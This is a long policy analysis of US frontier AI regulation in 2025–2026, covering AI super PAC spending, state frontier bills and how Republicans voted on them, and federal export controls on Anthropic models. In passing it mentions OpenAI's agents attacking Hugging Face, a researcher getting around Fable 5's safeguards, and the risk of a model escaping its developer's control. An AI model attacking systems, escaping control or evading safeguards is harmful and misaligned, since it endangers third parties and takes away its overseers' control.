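The charge is more plausible when applied to Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had little to change under a law requiring one, while a competitor with looser practices would have had to catch up. That would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but it doesn't show that its concern about safety was insincere, because a company that believes in a precaution will usually have taken it before asking the government to require it of everyone.

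### Leading the Future

In August 2025, while New York Governor Kathy Hochul was still considering the RAISE Act, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

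Most of Leading the Future's money came from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a compilation of Federal Election Commission (FEC) records by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $25 million from the Brockmans. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for the first three months of 2026, shows only one contribution, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company. OpenAI itself does not donate to political committees, according to Deseret News.

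The network claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April 2026, but FEC records show only $80.8 million by late November. The rest may have gone to its affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, or donors may have pledged it but never paid. Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

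Leading the Future has a separate super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Leading the Future gave each $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future gave each a further $10 million in the second quarter.

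By NDTV Profit's count, the network backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided. Many were running in safe seats, which makes that record less impressive. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. The network's largest spending in a contested race supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

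Winning candidates did not always agree with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, but he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent more opposing Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE, than it spent on any other candidate. It announced its campaign against him in November 2025, while he was running for Congress and before Hochul had signed his bill. The group attacked RAISE as part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American companies and help China.

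Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Groups that favor AI regulation spent about $19 million to help him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Bores lost to fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026. Lasher led 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

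Lasher's win was not a vote against frontier regulation. He had co-sponsored RAISE and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He was also the favorite, with $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you."

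The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin has an interest in making the attacks look like a failure, but Bores clearly gained support for some reason, since he finished four points behind the favorite.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Any such signal did not stop Illinois legislators from passing SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, while the ads against Bores were running.

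### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit called Public First Action.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Sledge found that Anthropic had barred the use of this gift in elections, though several news reports describe it as money for electing candidates. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

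Anthropic's employees also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million from them in FEC records, including $1 million from Amodei. The other donors are harder to trace because the nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to disclose them. The total in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) is the group's own figure.

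Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. One of the winners was Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and California's frontier law, SB 53. A little over four months earlier, New York Democrats had rejected the sponsor of their state's frontier law, so we can't infer much from either contest about how such a law affects a politician's career.

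### Meta's committees

Meta ran its own political committees and spent much of their money on state races, which Leading the Future mostly stayed out of. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), a tracker of federal and state filings, counts $1.6 million spent through March 6, 2026, by two committees linked to Meta. Forge the Future supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries.

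A donation from Meta to a state legislator isn't good evidence that the company opposes frontier laws, because state legislators also decide on social media, child safety and data centers, all of which matter to Meta. Money for state legislators could still affect frontier bills more directly than money for members of Congress.

### Which party the money helped

The two large networks have different partisan tilts, according to FEC records. The figures below come from Citation Needed and cover Leading the Future to late November 2026 and Public First to October.

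| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | None |

A few races account for most of the reason Leading the Future looks Republican in this table and Public First looks Democratic. Public First spent $13.2 million of its support for Democrats on Bores. Excluding that money, it spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. Leading the Future spent all of its opposition money against Bores. Excluding that money and the $5.2 million it spent supporting Graham, it spent $13.6 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats.

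Spending in Utah shows that party sometimes mattered little. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reported in June that the two networks had put a combined $1.3 million into the state's congressional primaries. Public First spent just under $1 million there on Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican who had once worked for Stewart. Leading the Future, which wanted to override state laws, backed Ben McAdams, a Democrat, and eventually spent $1.1 million on him, even though the White House had just opposed a Republican's frontier bill in the same state.

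Florida's 25th district had a similar reversal. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary. FEC records compiled by Citation Needed show that Public First spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer. Moskowitz beat Singer in November.

The main donors were more partisan than their super PAC. Miller and colleagues found that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, that the Brockmans gave $50 million, and that most of both sums went to Republicans.

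### How the developers' positions changed

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different positions in 2024 but both supported the Illinois bill by May 2026.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Thought the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs (August 2024) | Opposed (August 2024) | Meta opposed; Google welcomed the veto; Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported |
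| SB 53 | Endorsed (September 2025) | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead (August 2025) | Some of the largest companies campaigned against it |
| RAISE | Welcomed the signed version (December 2025) | Welcomed the signed version (December 2025) | Leading the Future attacked it |
| SB 315 | Endorsed (2026) | Endorsed (May 2026) | Three technology trade groups opposed |

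OpenAI changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). As late as April 2026, it was backing Illinois bill SB 3444. PPC Land (2026) reported that the bill would have protected frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, was a Democrat. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, described the two companies as supporting opposing bills that month.

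By the end of May, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, a move MultiState called a sudden change of heart. In July, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's position in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. She called the law "reverse federalism in action," meaning that states would adopt a shared framework one at a time until Congress made it national.

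Much of the industry did not support SB 315. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress as opponents. A company can stay quiet about a bill while its trade group opposes it, so silence from a company such as Google or Meta should not count as support.

### Why OpenAI endorsed SB 315

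SB 315 lacks the strictest parts of the bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, which probably made the company's endorsement possible. But OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, which was weaker than SB 315, so the content of the bills cannot be the whole reason.

A wish for one national rule explains the timing better. By the end of 2025, Congress had twice refused to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, and California and New York already required OpenAI to publish a framework and report incidents. Since OpenAI could not get rid of state laws, it had good reason to want them to match. O'Leary ended her article by asking for a "harmonized federal framework," and OpenAI has since cited the Illinois law to argue against stricter rules in Massachusetts.

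If OpenAI had wanted only uniform rules, it would have asked Illinois to copy California's law, without an annual audit. Instead, O'Leary singled out the audit for praise, and OpenAI later supported California's two bills on AI auditors. This suggests that OpenAI partly agreed with the audit requirement, though the requirement is a light burden because it measures OpenAI mainly against its own framework.

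Anthropic's support looks more like agreement with the laws themselves, because it also backed the Massachusetts tests, which would be costly for Anthropic too. But it did not fully endorse SB 1047, the strictest of the bills. No large developer has clearly supported a law that would let a state stop it from releasing a model.

### One cause or two?

Industry pressure began before the election, which is the best evidence that it was independent of the election. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta all lobbied Democrats against SB 1047 while Biden was president. Companies lobbied Democratic governors and legislators again in 2025 and 2026, and they would very probably have done the same if Harris had won.

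Money for both parties is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state laws, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans did not have 60 senators, so even a group that strongly preferred Republicans would have needed support from some Democrats. After the midterms, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in a statement that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes," NDTV Profit reported.

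The election changed how much the investors could get. In California and New York, they and other companies could help weaken a bill, but the governors still signed frontier laws. In Washington, Sacks, an investor who shared their views, was advising the president. Trump's December 2025 order called for a national policy to replace state AI laws, much as Leading the Future did. The similarity doesn't prove that donors wrote the policy, since Sacks and Trump may simply have agreed with them.

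At the federal level, industry pressure and partisan turnover were probably parts of the same process. The investors already wanted less regulation, and the election gave them allies who could deliver it. This also explains why the same pressure had milder effects where Democrats governed. Industry pressure still helps explain the content of the state laws, because no frontier law has passed over the united opposition of the leading developers.

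The next two years will provide clearer evidence. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending through the 2028 campaign. The group now needs a Democratic Congress to pass the federal law it wants. If its donors move their money toward Democrats while asking for the same law, they were mostly loyal to the policy. If they keep giving mainly to Republicans, who can no longer pass it, their alliance with Trump's party was about more than AI.

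## Did Republican legislators and voters share the federal position?

Many Republican state legislators did not share the White House's opposition to state frontier laws. About nine in ten of the Republicans who voted on the Illinois bill supported it, and nearly all of those in the New York Senate backed the RAISE Act in 2025. California's Republicans mostly withheld their votes from SB 53. Republican-controlled states passed many AI laws but no frontier law. There is less evidence about Republican voters.

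A Republican could disagree with the White House about whether frontier developers need binding rules, or about whether states may write them. A vote for a state bill implies disagreement on both points, while a governor who asks Congress for strict federal rules disagrees only about the need for rules.

### How Republicans voted on the four bills

The clearest roll call is the California Assembly's vote on SB 53, which passed 59 to 7 on September 12, 2025. California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) lists the names without party labels, but matching them to the Republican caucus shows that four of its 20 members voted for the bill, seven voted against it and nine did not vote. No Democrat voted against it.

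The nine who did not vote had all voted on the previous bill, about gambling, so they were probably in the chamber and chose to abstain. A California bill needs a majority of all members, so abstaining has the same practical effect as voting against it but is easier to defend to people on either side.

In the state Senate, Republican support for SB 53 seems to have fallen sharply between May and September. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 on May 28, and a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists all ten Republicans among the yes votes. The final version passed 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If all eight opponents were Republicans, as the Assembly vote suggests, at most two Republican senators supported the final bill.

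SB 1047 is harder to interpret. All four of its sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The first Senate vote was 32 to 1, but seven senators did not vote and Republicans held only about nine seats, so the bill could have reached that total with hardly any Republican support. Nine senators opposed it in August, which matches the number of Republicans in the Senate but doesn't prove that all nine were Republicans.

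New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, in "a near-unanimous vote" (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). Republicans held about a third of the seats, so most of them must have voted for it. The bill still banned dangerous releases at that point, which makes the vote especially useful evidence of Republicans' views.

Most Republicans in both chambers of the Illinois legislature voted for SB 315. In the Senate, the bill received 52 votes, and Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republicans supported it. The number was at most 14, because five Republicans voted against it. In the House, the bill received 110 votes, and Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats, so at least 32 of the 40 Republicans supported it.

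| Bill | Chamber and date | Total | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California Senate, August 2024 | 30–9 | Unclear from the total |
| SB 53, early version | California Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | 10 of 10 |
| SB 53, final version | California Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 4 of 20 |
| SB 53, final version | California Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | Probably 2 at most, of 10 |
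| RAISE, with release ban | New York Senate, June 2025 | Near-unanimous | Nearly all who voted |
| SB 315 | Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | 12 to 14 of 19 |
| SB 315 | Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0 | 32 to 40 of 40 |

The Illinois vote came five months after Trump's order against state AI laws and three months after the White House memo against Utah's HB 286. If Republican legislators generally followed the White House on this subject, Illinois should have been the most divided of the three states that passed laws. California was more divided than Illinois, and its legislators voted before Trump issued the order.

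### Weak bills, inattention or conviction?

Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, sees the Illinois result as a sign that Republicans were willing to help Democrats fill a gap left by the federal government. A skeptic could answer that legislators often vote for bills that do little or that they have barely read, and some of these bills fit each description.

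SB 53 is the best example of a weak bill attracting easy votes. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025), a committee paper from July 2025, lists the bill's subjects as whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Senator Wiener had not yet added the duty to publish a safety framework. The California State Assembly analysis of the much larger September bill still showed the Senate's earlier 37 to 0 vote at the top of the page, so a reader could easily think the Senate had unanimously approved frontier AI regulation.

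Republicans withdrew their support for SB 53 after it became stricter, as the skeptic would expect. But that same summer, the fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws peaked, the White House published its Action Plan, and companies began lobbying hard against the bill. Any of these could also have reduced Republican support.

SB 1047 shows the effect of attention more clearly, because opposition grew while the bill was getting weaker. Some senators who supported it in May 2024 probably had not expected it to become controversial.

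New York legislators had little time to study the final text of RAISE. Plural's *S 6953* (2025) records that the last amended version appeared on June 9, and that the bill left committee and passed both chambers on June 12. Legislatures pass many bills this way near the end of a session. However, New York State Senate (2025) records from that June show that senators still voted against some bills. They approved a study of children who care for relatives 59 to 0, but six opposed a bill on identifying lead water pipes and 21 opposed repealing an old law on venereal disease. Republicans who disliked RAISE could have voted against it without attracting much notice.

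RAISE was not a weak bill in June either. Its sponsor's office said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that it became law despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." But a sponsor has reason to emphasize the opposition, and much of the lobbying came after the vote, while Governor Hochul was deciding whether to sign, so it is unclear how much pressure Republican senators felt before they voted.

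The skeptic's case is weakest in Illinois. The bill included outside audits, and the state Senate's Republican leader had objected to the rules on auditors before he became a sponsor, so he evidently knew what was in it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill, so a Republican could support it without appearing hostile to the AI industry. There is also no public record of the White House lobbying Illinois Republicans the way it lobbied Utah's.

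In all three states, Democrats had enough seats to pass the bills alone, so a Republican senator who voted in favor risked little, except perhaps reputation, and did not change the outcome. These votes show that Republicans did not feel bound to oppose frontier laws, but they don't show that Republicans would have passed one if the decision had been theirs. The closest test of that was in Utah, where a mostly Republican committee approved HB 286 unanimously, but the House never voted on it.

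### Why Republican-led states passed AI laws but no frontier law

By July 1, 2026, 61 percent of Republican trifectas and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted some kind of AI law that year, according to Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. That is 14 of 23 Republican trifectas and 11 of 16 Democratic ones, so the gap would have closed if two more Republican trifectas had enacted one.

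Divided government seems to have mattered more than which party was in charge. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws, including only four of the 11 where the parties shared power. Some of that difference may disappear by the end of the year, since ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session.

Brennen's count treats all AI laws alike, and most of them have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Hayden (2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Only 33 (12 percent) placed specific duties on those who develop or use AI systems, and those laws came from 12 states, a few of them Republican-led. Another 82 dealt with deepfakes, and 43 were budget measures, such as funding for university courses. The laws Brennen counted are more recent, but a state can still be included without regulating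 any AI developer.

Republican legislators still supported some rules for business. Brennen describes restrictions on health insurers' use of AI in Iowa and on AI-driven pricing in Nebraska, and an Oklahoma law meant to make data centers pay for the power grid costs they create. Republican bills on companion chatbots were more likely than Democratic ones to include strong age checks and parental oversight. Levy reports that in the year HB 286 failed, Utah joined Connecticut and Washington in requiring AI developers to embed data that lets users tell whether AI made or altered a photo or video.

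So the difference between the parties was specific to frontier models. There are at least three reasons why Republican-led states would treat that subject differently:

- **White House opposition.** Besides the exemptions for child safety and data centers, the White House said it would not target laws that protect consumers, Levy reports. A frontier law had no such protection.
- **Local demand.** Voters can see a higher electricity bill or a child's conversations with a chatbot, while frontier AI is a low priority in most states of either party.
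- **Few attempts.** The frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee are too few to establish how Republican legislatures usually treat the subject.

White House opposition supports the partisan-turnover explanation. The other two reasons would apply under any president. Brennen's count cannot show how much each reason mattered, because it records only the result.

### Could the pattern be a coincidence?

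All three frontier laws passed in Democratic trifectas. To see how surprising that is, suppose that party made no difference and the laws fell at random among states under single-party control. In 2025, Democrats had 15 trifectas and Republicans had 23, for a total of 38. The first law would land in a Democratic state 15 times out of 38, the second would land in one of the remaining 14 Democratic states out of 37, and the third in one of 13 out of 36:

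(15 × 14 × 13) / (38 × 37 × 36) = 2,730 / 50,616, or about 5.4 percent

Virginia became a Democratic trifecta in January 2026, before Illinois acted, raising the number of Democratic trifectas to 16 and the total to 39. With California and New York removed, 14 of the remaining 37 trifectas were Democratic, including Illinois. Using the counts at each signing date gives 15/38 × 14/37 × 14/37, or about 5.7 percent.

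Researchers often reject chance as an explanation when its probability is below 5 percent, and this result is close to that threshold. But the calculation is much less informative than it looks, because small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers.

| Assumption | Chance of the result |
|---|---|
| Three independent laws, 2025 trifectas | 5.4% |
| Three independent laws, trifectas at each signing date | 5.7% |
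| Three independent laws, 2026 trifectas | 6.1% |
| Utah also passes one: at least three of four in Democratic states | 17.9% |
| California decides alone, and states of the same party copy it | 39.5% |

The last row shows the most serious problem. If New York and Illinois were following California, there was only one decision to explain, and it could have fallen in a Democratic state by chance, since 15 of the 38 trifectas were Democratic. The three states' decisions were probably partly independent, because Illinois added an audit and could have refused to copy anything.

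The calculation also gives Wyoming the same chance as California, although the two states differ greatly in size, legislative staff and the presence of AI companies.

Even a very low probability would show only that the result was related to party. The votes inside each state and the White House's dealings with Utah are better evidence of whether the tech-right coalition was responsible.

### What Republican governors asked for

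In September 2026, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called on Congress to create a national framework for AI development. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that Cox also wanted mandatory safety reports and that other Republican governors had joined Democrats in urging federal guardrails. Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a president with a high IQ.

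Cox was asking for two of the main parts of HB 286, the Utah bill that the White House had called unfixable seven months earlier. He and the White House agreed that Congress should set national rules for AI development, but disagreed about whether those rules should require anything of developers. This disagreement was hard to see in February, when Cox was mainly defending states' right to protect children from chatbots.

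His timing fits the events explanation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and no election had changed who governed Utah or the country. But Cox's earlier remarks had already allowed for federal rules on frontier models, so he may have become more outspoken without changing his mind.

On November 22, the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress for a framework that would preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes a division in which Washington oversees national and international risks, while states govern AI use in areas they already oversee.

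That offers little protection to SB 53, even though it sounds like a defense of state AI laws. An engineered pathogen or a model that escapes its developer's control is plainly a national risk, so under this division Congress would set the rules for frontier AI. The recommendation still conflicts with the White House's March framework, which would have put no new duties on frontier developers. Governors of both parties could give up state frontier laws and still insist that the federal government regulate frontier AI.

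Conservatives outside government took a similar view. Hayden disputes Sacks's claim that fifty states were going in fifty directions, but accepts that narrowly written federal preemption can be useful. He prefers Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal, which would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers, though neither exception clearly covers catastrophic risk.

### What Republican voters wanted

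State laws are a poor substitute for asking voters what they want, because legislators also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and advocates. The laws are therefore weak support for Hayden's argument that they express a growing consensus among Americans about how to govern AI. For the same reason, the absence of frontier laws in Republican-led states does not show that voters there opposed them.

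The January poll of Utah voters is more direct evidence. Each component of HB 286 had more than 90 percent support, which implies broad Republican support even without separate figures for each party. If half the voters polled were Republicans and all the non-Republicans supported a component, at least 80 percent of the Republicans must have supported it for the total to reach 90 percent.

The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for Trump's order against state AI laws, which 61 percent of Utah voters opposed. If every voter who was not a Republican opposed the order, only 22 percent of Republicans would have had to oppose it to reach that total. Most Utah Republicans could therefore have supported both HB 286 and the order that its opponents used against it. A voter may consistently hold both positions by liking safety rules and thinking that Washington should write them.

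But advocates of regulation paid for the poll, and support above 90 percent usually means that a question described a policy's benefits without its drawbacks. The California polls on SB 1047 showed how much wording can matter. The Utah poll also combined popular protections for children with rules on catastrophic risk, so some voters may have judged the whole bill by the parts about children.

Apart from Doug Fiefia's primary win in one Utah district, elections provide little evidence of Republican voters' views on frontier AI laws. No Republican-led state has held a referendum on one, and few voters anywhere are likely to choose a legislator because of one. Republican politicians were probably freer to support these laws than the White House's opposition suggested. They probably also faced less pressure from voters to do so than the polls implied.

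## Did federal policy change while the same coalition held power?

Federal policy tightened in 2026, but developers gained almost no new legal duties. With Trump still president and Republicans in control of Congress, the administration set up a system for testing the most dangerous models before release. It also forced two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks and had OpenAI delay the general release of one of its models. If partisan turnover alone explained the retreat from AI safety policy, little of this should have happened until the coalition lost power. But the coalition had changed too, because David Sacks, the investor who ran its AI policy, left his White House post in March, before any of these steps.

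### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with praise for his administration's removal of "overly burdensome regulation." It then gives federal agencies 60 days to build a review system for models that are unusually good at cyberattacks.

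Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Hospitals, banks and utilities could then find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had the same tools.

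Biden's reporting rule was binding and covered biological weapons, loss of control and hacking, whereas Trump's system is voluntary and covers only hacking. But Trump's system lets government experts use the model itself before release, while Biden's rule required companies to hand over test results. Trump also specified that this part of the order should not be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing system.

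Industry pressure shortened the government review in the order but did not prevent it. In May, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to postpone a version that allowed 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Pompilio (2026) found in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that, apart from the shorter review, the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22.

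### Which models the government held back

| Model | Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations | From April | None; the company's own decision |
| Fable 5 | License needed for any foreign user; Anthropic disabled the model for everyone | June 12 to 30 | Export control law |
| Mythos 5 | Same as Fable 5, but approved US organizations regained access on June 26 | June 12 to 30 | Export control law |
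| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI released it first to about 20 approved partners | June 26 to July 9 | A government request, linked to the June order |

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, models the company had launched that week. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

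The dispute began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The public evidence doesn't show who was right about the danger.

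Lutnick let approved partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Trump had said, however, that his June order did not authorize approval before release.

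OpenAI's restriction was milder. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 20 partners approved by Washington received the company's most powerful model first. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" taken at the government's request. It released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, after getting official permission, according to *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026). No law required OpenAI to wait, but refusing would have been risky because the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks before the limited release.

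### The legal basis for the Anthropic order

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two weak points. First, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Second, an export control normally applies to goods, software or technical information that crosses a border, but customers of Fable 5 never received a copy of the model. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, and in three advisory opinions between 2009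 and 2014 Commerce had said that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, also called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

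The administration had made Anthropic withdraw a model for 18 days, which none of the three state frontier laws would allow a state to do. Under SB 53, California can penalize Anthropic for breaking its own safety framework, but it can't make the company withdraw a model. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

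### Safety policy or a grudge against Anthropic?

The administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. Sacks had publicly attacked the company five months earlier. The Amazon report could have served as an excuse to punish Anthropic.

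The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this reading, because OpenAI was on better terms with the coalition than Anthropic was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given most of his political donations to Republicans. If the administration had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have had no reason to slow Anthropic's main competitor. The quarrel may still explain why Anthropic got a letter threatening criminal penalties while OpenAI got a request.

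### Was it still the same coalition?

Sacks announced his departure on March 26, 2026. Special government employees may work no more than 130 days in a 12-month period, and he said he had reached the end of his time, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Earlier that month he had publicly urged Trump to get out of the war with Iran, but the time limit was the only reason he gave for leaving. He left before Anthropic restricted Mythos, so the model's release cannot have caused his departure.

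After David Sacks left his post as AI and crypto czar, he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He also promised to keep promoting the framework for preempting state laws that the White House had published six days earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reports that Krishnan, another AI adviser, who had shaped the 2025 Action Plan, was due to leave at the end of June.

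Most of the people with formal power stayed. Trump was still president, and Republicans still held both chambers of Congress. Lutnick's reversal is the clearest example of a shift that a change of personnel cannot explain. In June 2025, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security." A year later, he cited national security when he restricted Anthropic's models.

A defender of the partisan-turnover explanation could answer that Sacks was the person who mattered. Michael Toscano, the conservative critic of Trump's AI policy, had blamed that policy on the president's "primary adviser." If he was right, we would expect policy to tighten after Sacks left, and it did. But this explanation makes the retreat depend more on one appointment than on the election. It also doesn't easily explain why technology billionaires could still get an order postponed in May, without Sacks in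 the White House. His departure probably made the June order easier to sign, but Mythos, rather than his departure, explains why the order concentrated on hacking.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's language changed much less than his administration's actions. In September he was still rejecting guardrails, and the Associated Press reported on September 29 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

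That same day, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but no court can enforce it.

An outside audit is also the main thing Illinois added to California's model, so the White House had accepted part of the idea while refusing to make it law. If a company breaks its promise, the Attorney General will be able to seek a penalty under Illinois's law. Under the accord, Trump can criticize the company or threaten it with some other power, as Lutnick did with export controls.

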